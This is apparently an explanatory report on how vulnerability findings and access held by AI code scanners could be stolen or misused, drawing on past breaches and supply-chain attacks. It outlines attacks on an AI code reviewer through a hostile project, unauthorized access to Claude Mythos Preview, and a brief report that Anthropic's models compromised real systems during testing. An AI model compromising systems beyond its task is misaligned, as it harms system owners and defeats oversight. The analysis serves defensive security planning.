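When the scanner reports the é flaw, it can automatically send a message to the bank's other software. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) mentions Slack, a chat service, and Jira, which companies use to track tasks. Clients can also export findings as spreadsheets. Each copy is subject to the rules of the tool that holds it, so a Jira ticket might be open to contractors who have no access to the code. Some tools may also have imported old findings a second time, because the November move gave them new identification numbers.

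OpenAI warns that if a reviewer posts a finding on a pull request (a proposed change to the code), everyone who can see the request can see the finding. In a public project, anyone can read it. Anthropic's plugin sets up its report folder so that Git ignores it, but some packaging tools don't respect that setting, so a company could accidentally ship a list of its software's flaws inside its product.

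Other companies may hold findings too. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Wiz and other security vendors have been building Claude into their products, and consultancies such as Deloitte and PwC help clients deploy it. A bank that buys a security audit through one of these firms also has to consider how that firm stores the findings and which of its staff can see them.

Who has the data also depends on the cloud service. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Amazon holds the retained inputs and outputs of clients that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic handles those of clients that use Claude Platform on AWS, which also runs through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic promises former zero-retention customers that none of its staff can read this material by default and that a tamper-proof log records every access by its approved reviewers. These promises cover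 conversations with the model, but the support page for *Claude Security* contains no equivalent for stored findings.

Findings in open-source code pass through the six triage firms and the maintainers. Anthropic names the firms, but its account of the programme doesn't include rules for how long they keep reports or when they must delete them. A maintainer's copy may sit in a volunteer's personal email account for years.

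Anthropic also has its own reason to keep these findings. To prove later what a finding contained, it must keep the exact text behind the published hash commitment, because changing a single character would produce a different hash. That text includes the steps for reproducing the flaw. If Anthropic deleted an unfixed finding to protect it from thieves, it could no longer use the hash to prove what the finding contained.

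### Training on customers' code

Anthropic promises never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, Google doesn't train its models on CodeMender clients' source code, and GitHub doesn't train language models on the data Autofix handles.

People who use personal accounts have less protection. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub can train on individual Copilot users' prompts and code snippets from 24 April onward, including those from private repositories, unless they opt out. GitHub still doesn't train on private code that it only stores. Changing the privacy settings in ChatGPT doesn't change OpenAI's separate setting for training on full Codex environments.

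These permissions matter because models can reproduce parts of their training data. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen tried to make code-writing models do this. One model with 16 billion parameters reproduced 47% of the samples they had identified as potentially extractable. Larger models memorised more. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, found that models are also more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

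A library that thousands of projects have copied is therefore at greater risk than a finding that appears once. An attacker also usually needs to supply the beginning of a passage to get the rest. If a provider trained on the bank's findings, questioning the model would be a much less reliable way to steal them than copying the database. But memorised text would be harder to remove than a database row, and anyone with access to the model could try to extract it.

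The contractual promises cover customers' data, but not Anthropic's findings from its own scans of open-source code. Anthropic does not say in its account of the scanning programme whether it trains on those findings.

### What deletion removes

A model doesn't need to have memorised the é flaw to report it again, because it can find the mistake afresh by reading the code. Deleting the stored finding removes the results of the earlier work, including the tested attack and the staff's notes, but doesn't fix the flaw or reduce the model's skill. A second search might miss the flaw, since Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings.

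Anyone who wants to repeat the search also needs the code. The open-source library is free to download, but a thief would first have to steal the code for the bank's private system, so deleting the findings protects the bank more than it protects the library. That protection is weaker if the provider still holds a working token for the bank's repository. A bank that leaves the service should therefore revoke the scanner's access as well as ask the provider to delete the findings.

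Customers may have to ask Anthropic to delete a finding, because the support page for *Claude Security* explains how to resolve, dismiss and reopen findings but not how to delete them. In products where Anthropic offers timed deletion, it permanently removes expired data from its back-end systems, sometimes over several days, with exceptions for flagged content and legal duties. It can't recall copies outside its systems, such as a Jira ticket, an exported spreadsheet or a report in a maintainer's inbox.

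Willing advises companies to ask what "zero retention" covers, since a provider that discards prompts may still keep logs, metadata and safety signals. Buyers of a code scanner also need to ask about its findings. Anthropic refers customers to a technical white paper for its controls on retained prompts, but the support page for its scanner doesn't cover whether backups preserve deleted findings, which employees can open a client's project or what happens to the archived originals. OpenAI's help page for its scanner doesn't cover the first two points either.

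## When collections of unfixed flaws were stolen

Thieves stole collections of unfixed flaws long before AI auditors existed. Most victims were software makers whose records covered only their own products, so no past theft quite matches what an AI provider could lose. But these thefts are still the best evidence of how thieves get in, how long they go unnoticed and whether attacks follow.

### Mozilla and Microsoft

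Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tracks problems in its software in a database called Bugzilla. Most entries are public, but only certain users can open those about sensitive security flaws. In September 2015 Mozilla announced that someone had broken into one of these users' accounts. The user had apparently used the same password on another website, where it was exposed in a data breach. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) dates the first confirmed intrusion to September 2014, with some signs of access a year earlier.

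The intruder opened 185 restricted entries. Of these, 110 had nothing to do with software security and 22 described minor flaws. The other 53 described severe flaws, but Mozilla had fixed 43 of them in the released version of Firefox by the time the intruder read about them. That left ten severe flaws that an attacker could use against an up-to-date browser. Mozilla fixed two of them within a week of the intruder's access and five more within 36 days. The last three remained unfixed for 131, 157 and 335 days.

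Mozilla believes the intruder used one of the ten in an attack that collected private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the other nine. The flaw used in the attack was not one of the three that stayed open longest, and Mozilla fixed it less than 36 days after the intruder read about it. Starting in January, Anthropic will give maintainers a similar period, 30 days, for serious flaws. That would therefore leave a thief enough time to exploit one.

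By 27 August Mozilla had fixed every flaw the intruder could have used, and it told the public eight days later. It also reset the passwords of everyone with access to sensitive entries and made them use two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. It then cut the number of people with access and limited what each could see.

Mozilla could work all this out because Bugzilla's logs recorded which entries the intruder opened and when. A client of a hosted AI scanner would need similar records after a theft, including the discovery dates that *Claude Security* lost in its November move.

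Microsoft had suffered a similar theft two years before Mozilla's announcement, but kept it quiet. The public learned of it in October 2017, when five former employees described it to Reuters. Interaksyon's *BACK IN 2013* (2017) carries the full Reuters report. A skilled hacking group had used a flaw in the Java programming language to infect employees' Mac computers at several technology companies, including Apple, Facebook and Twitter, and then moved into the companies' networks. At Microsoft the group reached an internal database, protected by little more than a password, of flaws in the company's own software, including critical, unfixed ones in Windows.

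Microsoft discovered the theft in early 2013. The number of flaws taken and the length of the intrusion are not public. The former employees thought the company had probably fixed the flaws within months. Eric Rosenbach, a senior US defence official at the time, told Reuters that such information would be a "skeleton key" to hundreds of millions of computers.

Microsoft tried to find out whether the thieves had used the stolen information. It checked when each flaw was added to the database and when it was patched, then compared those dates with break-ins at other organisations. Microsoft found that attackers had used some of the flaws, but concluded that they could have learned about them elsewhere. This conclusion helped it justify not disclosing the theft.

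Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to settle the question. Microsoft relied on automatic crash reports from Windows, but most sophisticated attacks don't cause crashes, and computers that hold government secrets are the least likely to send such reports. Two current employees told Reuters that the company stood by its assessment.

Two people can independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery, so an attack that uses a stolen flaw looks much like an attack by someone who found the flaw themselves. Better data would only partly solve this problem for the study. The three former employees were probably right that Microsoft couldn't rule out a link.

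Microsoft later separated the database from its corporate network and required two forms of authentication. Reuters knew of only one other such theft from a software company, at Mozilla. Since Microsoft kept the theft from its database secret for four years, others may well have gone unreported.

### F5 and the emergency directive

F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of devices and programs that direct and filter traffic for large organisations, including banks and government agencies. The company detected a break-in on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it in a securities filing on 15 October, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). The intruders, whom investigators later linked to China, had been inside F5's network for at least 12 months.

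They stole some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. They also copied notes about a small percentage of customers, including some notes on troubleshooting and requests for fixes. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief did not explain how the intruders got in, but conceded that the company's defences had been "strong in some places and not in others."

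The number of unfixed flaws the intruders learned about is also unclear. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counted 44 new CVE records in the updates F5 released that October, but some of those flaws may not have been in the stolen files. F5 said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or let an attacker run code remotely.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) nevertheless issued an emergency directive on the day of the announcement. The directive warns of an "imminent threat" to federal networks, according to the text circulated by the French academic network's security team in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025). CISA was worried about the stolen source code as well as the flaws, because the thieves could study the code and run it to find new weaknesses. AI auditors do this kind of search for their clients, so someone who steals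 code today can use a model for much of it.

CISA ordered civilian agencies to list all their BIG-IP products and check whether the devices' control pages were open to the public internet. The agencies had until 22 October to update the main products and until 31 October for the rest, and had to install any later update within a week. They also had to disconnect public-facing devices that F5 no longer supported, unless they could show that a critical task depended on them. F5 counted 24,000 downloads of the new software in the first week.

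CISA could issue such a specific order because the stolen information concerned one company's products, and that company had patches ready. If thieves took an AI provider's findings, a similar order would have to cover hundreds of unrelated projects, most of which would not yet have a patch.

A week after the announcement, F5 had seen no attacks that used the stolen flaws. In March 2026, it learned that attackers were exploiting a BIG-IP flaw it had patched on the day it announced the theft. F5 had thought the flaw could only make a device stop working, but it let an attacker take control without logging in, and F5 raised its severity score to 9.8 out of 10.

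Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that the October patch works, but that F5 has not established when the attacks began, so some devices may have been compromised before their owners could install the patch. No public evidence shows that the attackers learned of the flaw from the stolen files. They could also have found it by comparing the patched software with the old version.

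Maintainers probably rate severity more accurately than Claude does, but F5 knew its own code and still missed the worst use of this flaw for months. Someone who stole a collection of flaws might find something valuable among those the owner had put off fixing because they seemed minor.

F5 responded by improving how it monitors and patches its systems and installing CrowdStrike's detection software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own network. It also hired two security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, which checked its code and release process for hidden changes like those behind the SolarWinds attack and found none.

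### An employee at HackerOne

HackerOne is a closer precedent for an AI provider in one respect, because it holds reports of flaws in many companies' software. It runs bug bounties for those companies, and its staff triage the reports, so they can read detailed descriptions of the flaws.

In April 2022 HackerOne gave a new employee this access. Over the next two and a half months, the employee read researchers' reports and contacted seven customers outside the platform under a false name. The employee reported the same flaws to them in the hope of a reward, and some of them paid.

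According to The Stack, one customer told HackerOne on 22 June about a report that closely resembled one it had already received. Duplicates are common in bug bounties because researchers often find the same flaws, but the customer doubted that this was a coincidence. HackerOne checked its access logs and identified the employee in less than a day. It then cut off the employee's access, dismissed them and reviewed everything they had opened.

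HackerOne has not said how many unfixed flaws the employee saw. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people's bounties* (2022) reports that HackerOne did not believe anyone had used the flaws in attacks, and that it notified the affected customers. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*, HackerOne said it had further strengthened its defenses.

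The investigation was quick, but it began only because the employee tried to sell the flaws to the companies that owned the software. If the employee had sold them to a criminal group or a foreign government, no customer would have received a strange duplicate report and complained. An employee at an AI provider could steal and sell findings from banks, browsers and operating systems, perhaps with ready-made demonstrations of each attack.

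Duplicate findings are also less suspicious than they were in 2022. Companies that use similar models to search the same code often find the same flaws, so a customer who received a stolen finding today would have less reason to doubt that the sender had found it honestly.

### The Shadow Brokers

The most destructive case began at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Unlike Mozilla, Microsoft and F5, the NSA collected flaws in other people's software, and it kept some of them secret to use for spying. It had also turned them into tools that an operator could run without understanding the flaws.

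In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some of these tools and offering others for sale. The first batch attacked firewalls, including Cisco's. The public still doesn't know who the group was or how it got the tools.

In January 2017 the group advertised a set of tools for attacking Windows. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers over a network. An attacker could run code on a computer by sending it specially made messages, without needing a password or a click from the user. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for more than five years. It reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised the tool was no longer secret.

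On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other Windows tools on 14 April. Microsoft said that fully updated, supported versions of Windows were safe from the tools. By the definition used here, EternalBlue's flaw was no longer a zero-day when the tool was published, because a fix had existed for 31 days.

On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, somebody released WannaCry, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It encrypted each computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to infect other computers. It reached hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. It spread through computers whose owners had not installed the March patch, and through those running old versions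 of Windows for which Microsoft had not released a public patch. After the attack started, Microsoft issued an emergency fix for some of these versions, including Windows XP. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, more than three months after the patch. Its makers, whom the United States and Britain identified as Russia's military, first spread it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It used EternalBlue and another stolen NSA tool to move through company networks. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could let it into patched ones. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand but in practice destroyed data. The US government put the damage at about $10 billion.

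Thieves can still exploit a stolen flaw after a fix exists if enough people are slow to install it. If an AI provider learned of the theft of a flaw in shared code, such as the é flaw in the payment library, it could warn the maintainers and help them release a patch within days. Each bank and shop would still have to install the patch, and the provider might not know which ones use the library, since anyone can download an open-source library without telling its makers.

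The NSA case also differs from the others because the tools became public. A spy agency that stole findings would probably use them quietly on a few targets, as the person who broke into Bugzilla seems to have done. The groups behind WannaCry and NotPetya may never have been able to steal the NSA's tools, but they could download them once the Shadow Brokers published them.

After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the NSA's loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and blamed the agency for hoarding flaws. Given that criticism, Silicon UK considered the later news that Microsoft's own database of flaws had been stolen embarrassing for the company. The comparison is only partly fair, because Microsoft kept its database to fix the flaws, while the NSA left its flaws open on purpose. An AI provider's intentions resemble Microsoft's. But while it holds thousands of unreported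 findings, the software's makers can't fix those flaws, just as they couldn't fix the ones the NSA kept, whatever the reason for the delay.

In November 2017 the US government published the rules by which it decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Details of flaws also leak through people who are allowed to know them. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security firms details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches, so that makers of firewalls or antivirus software can prepare to block attacks on customers who haven't yet updated.

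In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, code that could crash unpatched computers appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from the original report in the code. Microsoft had shared that data with the programme's members. In May it expelled one of them, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

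A second possible leak was more serious but less certain. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft traced the first attempts to 7 July, a day before it released its patches and about two weeks after it began briefing members of the programme. It investigated whether a member had leaked the details. The timing fits a leak, but the attackers could have found the flaws independently. The first patches were also incomplete, so some later break-ins did not depend on information from before the patches were released.

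That August, Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These firms now receive a written description instead, which reduces what they can leak. However, thieves would also have found only a description for many flaws in an ordinary bug database.

An AI provider that shares findings with outside triage firms depends on every firm to keep them secret. Anthropic uses six, each of which sees only some of the findings. The firms need the demonstration exploit to do their work, so Anthropic couldn't simply withhold it as Microsoft has done.

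### The PHP leak of October 2026

The most recent evidence comes from two flaws in the programming language PHP, known together as PHP2Shell, which AI auditing helped discover. About 70% of the websites whose programming language is known use PHP. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of the flaws. A request could reach PHP's memory limit while PHP was still preparing data, and PHP would leave the half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who timed this well could run code on the server without logging in.

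A conventional audit found the first signs of this flaw in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that work on a fix then stalled for months. The developers disagreed over how to repair the flaw without breaking other software, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

That changed on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif reported a working attack. Calif had been auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

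The fix then had to reach many people before the public heard about it. PHP's developers publish source code, which Linux distributions and hosting companies turn into the versions that people install. Close to 100 vendors received early notice under an embargo, an agreement not to say or release anything until a set time. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that firewall companies such as Cloudflare also got time to prepare rules to protect sites that were slow to update.

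The secrecy lasted until 20 October, two days before the planned release. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a post on the forum Hacker News revealed the two flaws' official identifiers and the range of affected versions. The poster later said they hadn't known about the embargo. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake and deleted it, but copies had already spread. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, notes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details that would have helped people protect themselves.

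PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of open-source software, published the fix at 07:41 that day. Attackers could study the fix before most PHP users could install it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended breaking the embargo by arguing that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) contrasts this with the reply of Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, who said vendors had seen only probing and attempted attacks. Barnes agrees with Adermann because somebody is always probing servers, and no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

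According to Lorenc, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, before it had received the details, Chainguard asked a leading AI model to look for bad flaws in PHP and found the same problem. If this is right, a thief would hardly need the findings. The thief could use a list of projects with serious unfixed flaws to decide where to send a model, and the code for open-source software is free to download. A provider should therefore guard the names of affected projects almost as closely as the findings.

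One success doesn't show how often this would work. Chainguard specialises in this kind of software, and several other teams had already found the flaw, so it may have been unusually easy for current models to spot.

Someone else may also have been trying to exploit the flaws by then. Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was 17 October, three days before the forum post. The attacker might have learned of the flaws from someone inside the embargo or found them independently, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

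*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the release. Barnes notes that the PHP Foundation had identified no working exploit at the time of the release. The security site OffSeq later listed confirmed attacks, including compromises of Palo Alto Networks devices. On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline because of the flaws.

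The danger may last much longer than the leak. Cisco's research group Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched, partly because so many run versions the project no longer supports. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November the developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete.

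### How an AI provider's collection differs

The aftermath of a theft would be harder to manage if the stolen flaws were spread across many projects. Mozilla could fix its ten flaws before it told anyone about the intruder because it made the software. Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects and cannot release a patch for any of them by itself. It would have to warn all the maintainers at once, and each warning would increase the risk that the news spread before the fixes were ready. Preparing the PHP release for two flaws took more than two months, even though the project has several full-time developers.

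Anthropic's collection is also far larger, with about 8,000 real flaws among its unreported candidates even by the lower estimate. But Mozilla's ten were all severe flaws in a major browser, and many of Anthropic's may be trivial or in little-used programs. A thief would have to sort through them, but a capable model could do much of that work.

Ready-made exploits reduce the time and skill an attack requires. A demonstration exploit from an AI auditor is usually less useful to attackers than EternalBlue, since it may only crash a program in a test container. But it proves that the flaw is real and shows how to trigger it, which is a good start for anyone with a model that can write the rest of the attack.

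| Case | Breadth | Unfixed flaws exposed | Exploits | What the case establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | One company's products | Number not public | Flaw descriptions | A victim may never learn whether thieves used its flaws |
| Mozilla, 2015 | One company's products | 10 severe | Not stated | A flaw open for less than 36 days can be enough for an attack |
| HackerOne, 2022 | Many customers | Number not public | Researchers' detailed reports | One new employee can misuse several customers' findings |
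| F5, 2025 | One company's products | Number not public | Not stated, but thieves took source code | Intruders can stay for a year, and owners can underrate a flaw |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | Windows, firewalls and other products | None in fully updated, supported Windows when the Windows tools became public | Finished attack tools | A patch doesn't stop attacks on computers that lack it |
| Microsoft's early warnings, 2012 | One Windows feature | 1 before the patch | Demonstration code | A single authorised recipient can leak a flaw |
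| PHP, 2026 | One language, used by about 70% of websites | 2 | A working attack, shown on video | A hint can be enough for someone with an AI model |
| Anthropic's open-source findings | 680 projects with reported flaws, and others not yet told | Probably thousands | Demonstration exploits for many findings | No known theft has combined this breadth and number |

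## When attackers take over a security tool or its access

A thief who broke into a hosted code scanner might find its access to clients' code more useful than its findings. That access would let the thief come back later, read new code and perhaps change it, whereas stolen findings only describe a client's software as it was on the day they were copied. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, and attackers have carried out several through monitoring and security tools.

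### The access clients give

The harm depends partly on what the stolen access allows. For code on services such as GitLab and Bitbucket, Anthropic asks *Claude Security* clients only for a token that can read the repository. Anyone who steals a read-only token can copy the code, including passwords left in old versions, but can't change it. An app that proposes fixes usually needs write permission too, because it has to save the new code somewhere before anyone can review it.

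A client's employees can also create tokens that connect other programs to the scanner. Each token has its creator's permissions, which may include reading findings and marking them as resolved. An attacker could steal a token from the bank in the earlier example, without breaking into Anthropic, and use it to read the record of the é flaw and then mark it as resolved. The finding's history would show the change, but the bank might not look there until after an attack.

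Clients that run a tool such as Anthropic's plugin on their own computers still have to trust the tool's updates.

| Access | Why the tool needs it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | To read code | Copy the code and any passwords in its history |
| App with write permission | To propose fixes | Change code, within limits the client sets |
| Employee's token for the scanner | To connect other programs | Read findings and close them |
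| Updates to a tool on the client's computers | To improve the tool | Run harmful code on those computers |

### SolarWinds, step by step

The best-known attack through a supplier's updates began at SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes Orion, a program for monitoring large computer networks. Orion needs broad access. A server running it can monitor much of a customer's equipment and often stores the passwords for logging in to that equipment.

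By September 2019 intruders were inside SolarWinds' network, and the public still doesn't know how they got in. The US and British governments later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. That autumn the intruders made a harmless change to SolarWinds' Orion software, apparently to see whether anyone would notice.

In February 2020 the intruders installed a program on SolarWinds' build server, the machine that turns programmers' source code into a finished product. Each time the server started to build Orion, the program replaced one source file with an altered version and then put the original back, so a programmer who checked the source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

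SolarWinds then signed the finished update. A digital signature lets customers check that a file came from the supplier and has not changed since it was signed. The altered update passed this check because the intruders had changed it before it was signed. SolarWinds released the first altered update in March, and about 18,000 customers received one.

The hidden code waited up to two weeks on each customer's server before contacting the attackers. The attackers checked whose network each copy was in and ignored almost all of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers had gone on to compromise, well under 1% of the customers who received the update. In these networks the attackers stole or forged login credentials, so they no longer needed Orion to get in.

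Short accounts sometimes leave out this distinction. *National Security Risks of Late-Stage Capitalism*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes the hack as giving the attackers access to the networks of some 18,000 customers. The attackers had openings into many of those networks, but there is no evidence that they used most of those openings.

One of the victims the attackers chose, FireEye, was unusually likely to catch them because it was a security company that investigated break-ins. Its staff began investigating after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. On 8 December 2020 FireEye announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to imitate attackers when testing clients' defences. Five days later it revealed that the intruders had come in through an Orion update. CISA told federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion,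 almost nine months after the first altered update.

The tools stolen from FireEye contained no zero-days, so the company could respond openly. It published over 300 rules for detecting or blocking the tools and a list of the known flaws that clients should patch first. An AI provider whose findings were stolen would have a much harder time responding openly, because a public rule that blocks attacks on an unfixed flaw can also help attackers locate the flaw.

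### An auditor's access and Orion's

The SolarWinds attackers gained access but no catalogue of flaws, so they had to explore each network after entering it. In 2020 people did most of this work, which limited how many victims the attackers could pursue. An attacker who took over an AI auditor might get both the access and the catalogue. The bank's threat model, for example, would show which server can write to the ledger before the attacker had touched any of the bank's systems. AI agents could also explore many networks at once, though each additional victim would make detection more likely.

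In other ways, an AI auditor would give an attacker less than Orion did. A hosted scanner doesn't run inside the client's network with the passwords to its equipment. It works on source code, and a change to source code normally has to pass review and then a build before it reaches a working system. The SolarWinds attackers avoided review by changing the code during the build. A malicious fix from an AI auditor would be visible to the client in a proposed change.

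Reviewing fixes protects some clients more than others. A bank that receives two fixes a month can examine them closely, but a team that receives 50 a day may approve most of them after a quick look. The reviewer would also see that the fix came from the auditor's real account, but that would not make the code safe, just as SolarWinds' genuine signature did not make its compromised update safe. A company that lets approved fixes go live automatically has even less time to catch a mistake.

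The SolarWinds attack complicates the usual advice to install updates quickly, because it reached organisations through an update they installed. Prompt patching is still the better habit for most software, since few updates are malicious and waiting leaves known flaws open. WannaCry, the 2017 worm that used a stolen NSA tool, hurt organisations that had not installed a patch. But a client that wants to install a provider's fix within hours has little opportunity to check whether someone has tampered with it.

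Schneier's essay focuses on why SolarWinds was poorly protected. He argues that its owners saved money on security because customers couldn't judge a supplier's defences before buying and would bear most of the harm from an attack. A security adviser reportedly quit after the company ignored recommendations. In 2019 the password for its update server was reportedly "solarwinds123", though no one has shown that the attackers used it.

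This argument applies fairly well to AI auditors. A bank can test whether a scanner finds flaws, but it can't easily test how well the provider guards its access tokens. If someone stole them, the bank and its customers would suffer most of the direct damage. The provider would have a strong reason to prevent this, since a breach would embarrass a company that sells security. But embarrassment may not be enough, since SolarWinds survived the attack and kept most of its customers.

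### The Trivy compromise and its victims

In March 2026 attackers took over Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws and for passwords left in code. Trivy resembles an AI auditor more closely than Orion does. Many companies run it automatically whenever they build a product, so it runs in the same environment as the passwords and keys that the build process uses.

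The attackers had stolen a credential from the Trivy project a few weeks earlier. Aqua discovered the intrusion and replaced its credentials, but not completely, so the attackers kept some access. On 19 March they used it to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected nearly all the version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on to their own code, so even a company that had chosen an old version and never updated it could receive that code. The add-on still scanned for flaws, but first it collected credentials from the build system and sent them to the attackers.

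The attackers could use credentials stolen from one project to tamper with another. LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs use many companies' AI models, ran Trivy in its build process. On 24 March the attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole credentials from the computers that installed them. The EU's cybersecurity service traced a data theft from one of the European Commission's cloud accounts to a key stolen through Trivy.

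LiteLLM's users included Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the LiteLLM compromise to one group, TeamPCP, and the break-in at Mercor to another, Lapsus$. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including personal information about its recruits. Mercor also handled data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach.

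The article repeats an allegation that LiteLLM was compromised because of fake security certifications from Delve, a supplier that helped companies get certified. This explanation is weak because a worthless certification wouldn't let an intruder in, though it might explain why nobody noticed poor defences. LiteLLM's developers traced the compromise to Trivy.

One possible defence is pinning, which means using only a fixed version of a program that someone has already checked. *Anthropic Mythos, Security Program Politics, Vulnerability Research is Cooked*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, suggests alongside a sponsor's advertisement for a pinning service that pinning would prevent many recent supply-chain attacks. The claim is right about this kind of attack. Companies that had pinned Trivy's add-on by its exact digital fingerprint did not receive the altered code, but those that had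 pinned it by version label did, because the attackers could move the labels. Pinning also delays genuine fixes until someone checks the new version.

The attackers who compromised Trivy had to collect credentials from each victim's build system as the scanner ran. A hosted AI auditor already has access to many clients, so an attacker might find their tokens in one place. The provider would then have to revoke the tokens before the attacker could use them. Aqua missed some of its own credentials when it tried to revoke them. An AI provider might also need thousands of clients to replace their credentials, along with any passwords the attacker had found in their code.

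### A key to a million repositories

Researchers at Kudelski Security showed how a single mistake at CodeRabbit could expose that many clients. CodeRabbit is an AI code reviewer that comments on proposed changes to a program. Like *Claude Security*, it reaches its clients' code on GitHub through an app. In January 2025 the researchers sent it a project prepared for the attack. CodeRabbit analysed the project with an outside tool, which ran the researchers' code on CodeRabbit's server.

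The server held the private key that CodeRabbit's app used to identify itself to GitHub. With this key, the researchers could have read and changed code in about one million repositories, some of them private. They reported the flaw to CodeRabbit, which switched off the tool within hours and replaced its keys. CodeRabbit found no sign that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. The researchers published the details in August.

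One key could open so many repositories because of how GitHub apps work. Each client decides which repositories an app may open, and GitHub issues temporary passes limited to those repositories. But the company that runs the app can use its private key to request a pass for any client, and so can anyone who steals the key. If clients supply their own tokens instead, as *Claude Security* clients on GitLab do, no single key works for everyone, though this helps less if the provider stores all the tokens together.

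Nobody knows how many of the million repositories a real attacker could have changed without being caught. Many projects require a person to approve changes before they enter the main version, and the owners might have noticed a strange change. Copying private code would have been harder to notice, and the attacker could then have searched the copy for passwords and flaws without touching the repository again.

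CodeRabbit's mistake was to run a stranger's project where it could reach a valuable key. Any tool that tests suspicious code takes a similar risk. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a security company whose scanner automatically installed a hostile package and lost credentials to it. An AI auditor is especially exposed because it often has to run the software it examines to check whether a flaw is real. Anthropic runs its open-source scans in sealed containers, which greatly reduce this danger if they hold no keys.

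### Strangers with access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a few people in a private online forum started using it without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

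One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group combined this person's access with a guess about where Anthropic had put the model online. They based the guess on Anthropic's past practices, which they knew from data stolen in the Mercor breach. According to Tom's Hardware, the useful information was the naming formats of Anthropic's earlier models.

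The Trivy attack therefore contributed to the Mythos incident within 19 days, through LiteLLM and then Mercor. Its part was small, because knowing the model's address might have been useless without the contractor's access. Online addresses are hard to keep secret, particularly when they follow a pattern, but if Anthropic had restricted the contractor's account to the models it needed, the group could have guessed the address correctly and still not got in.

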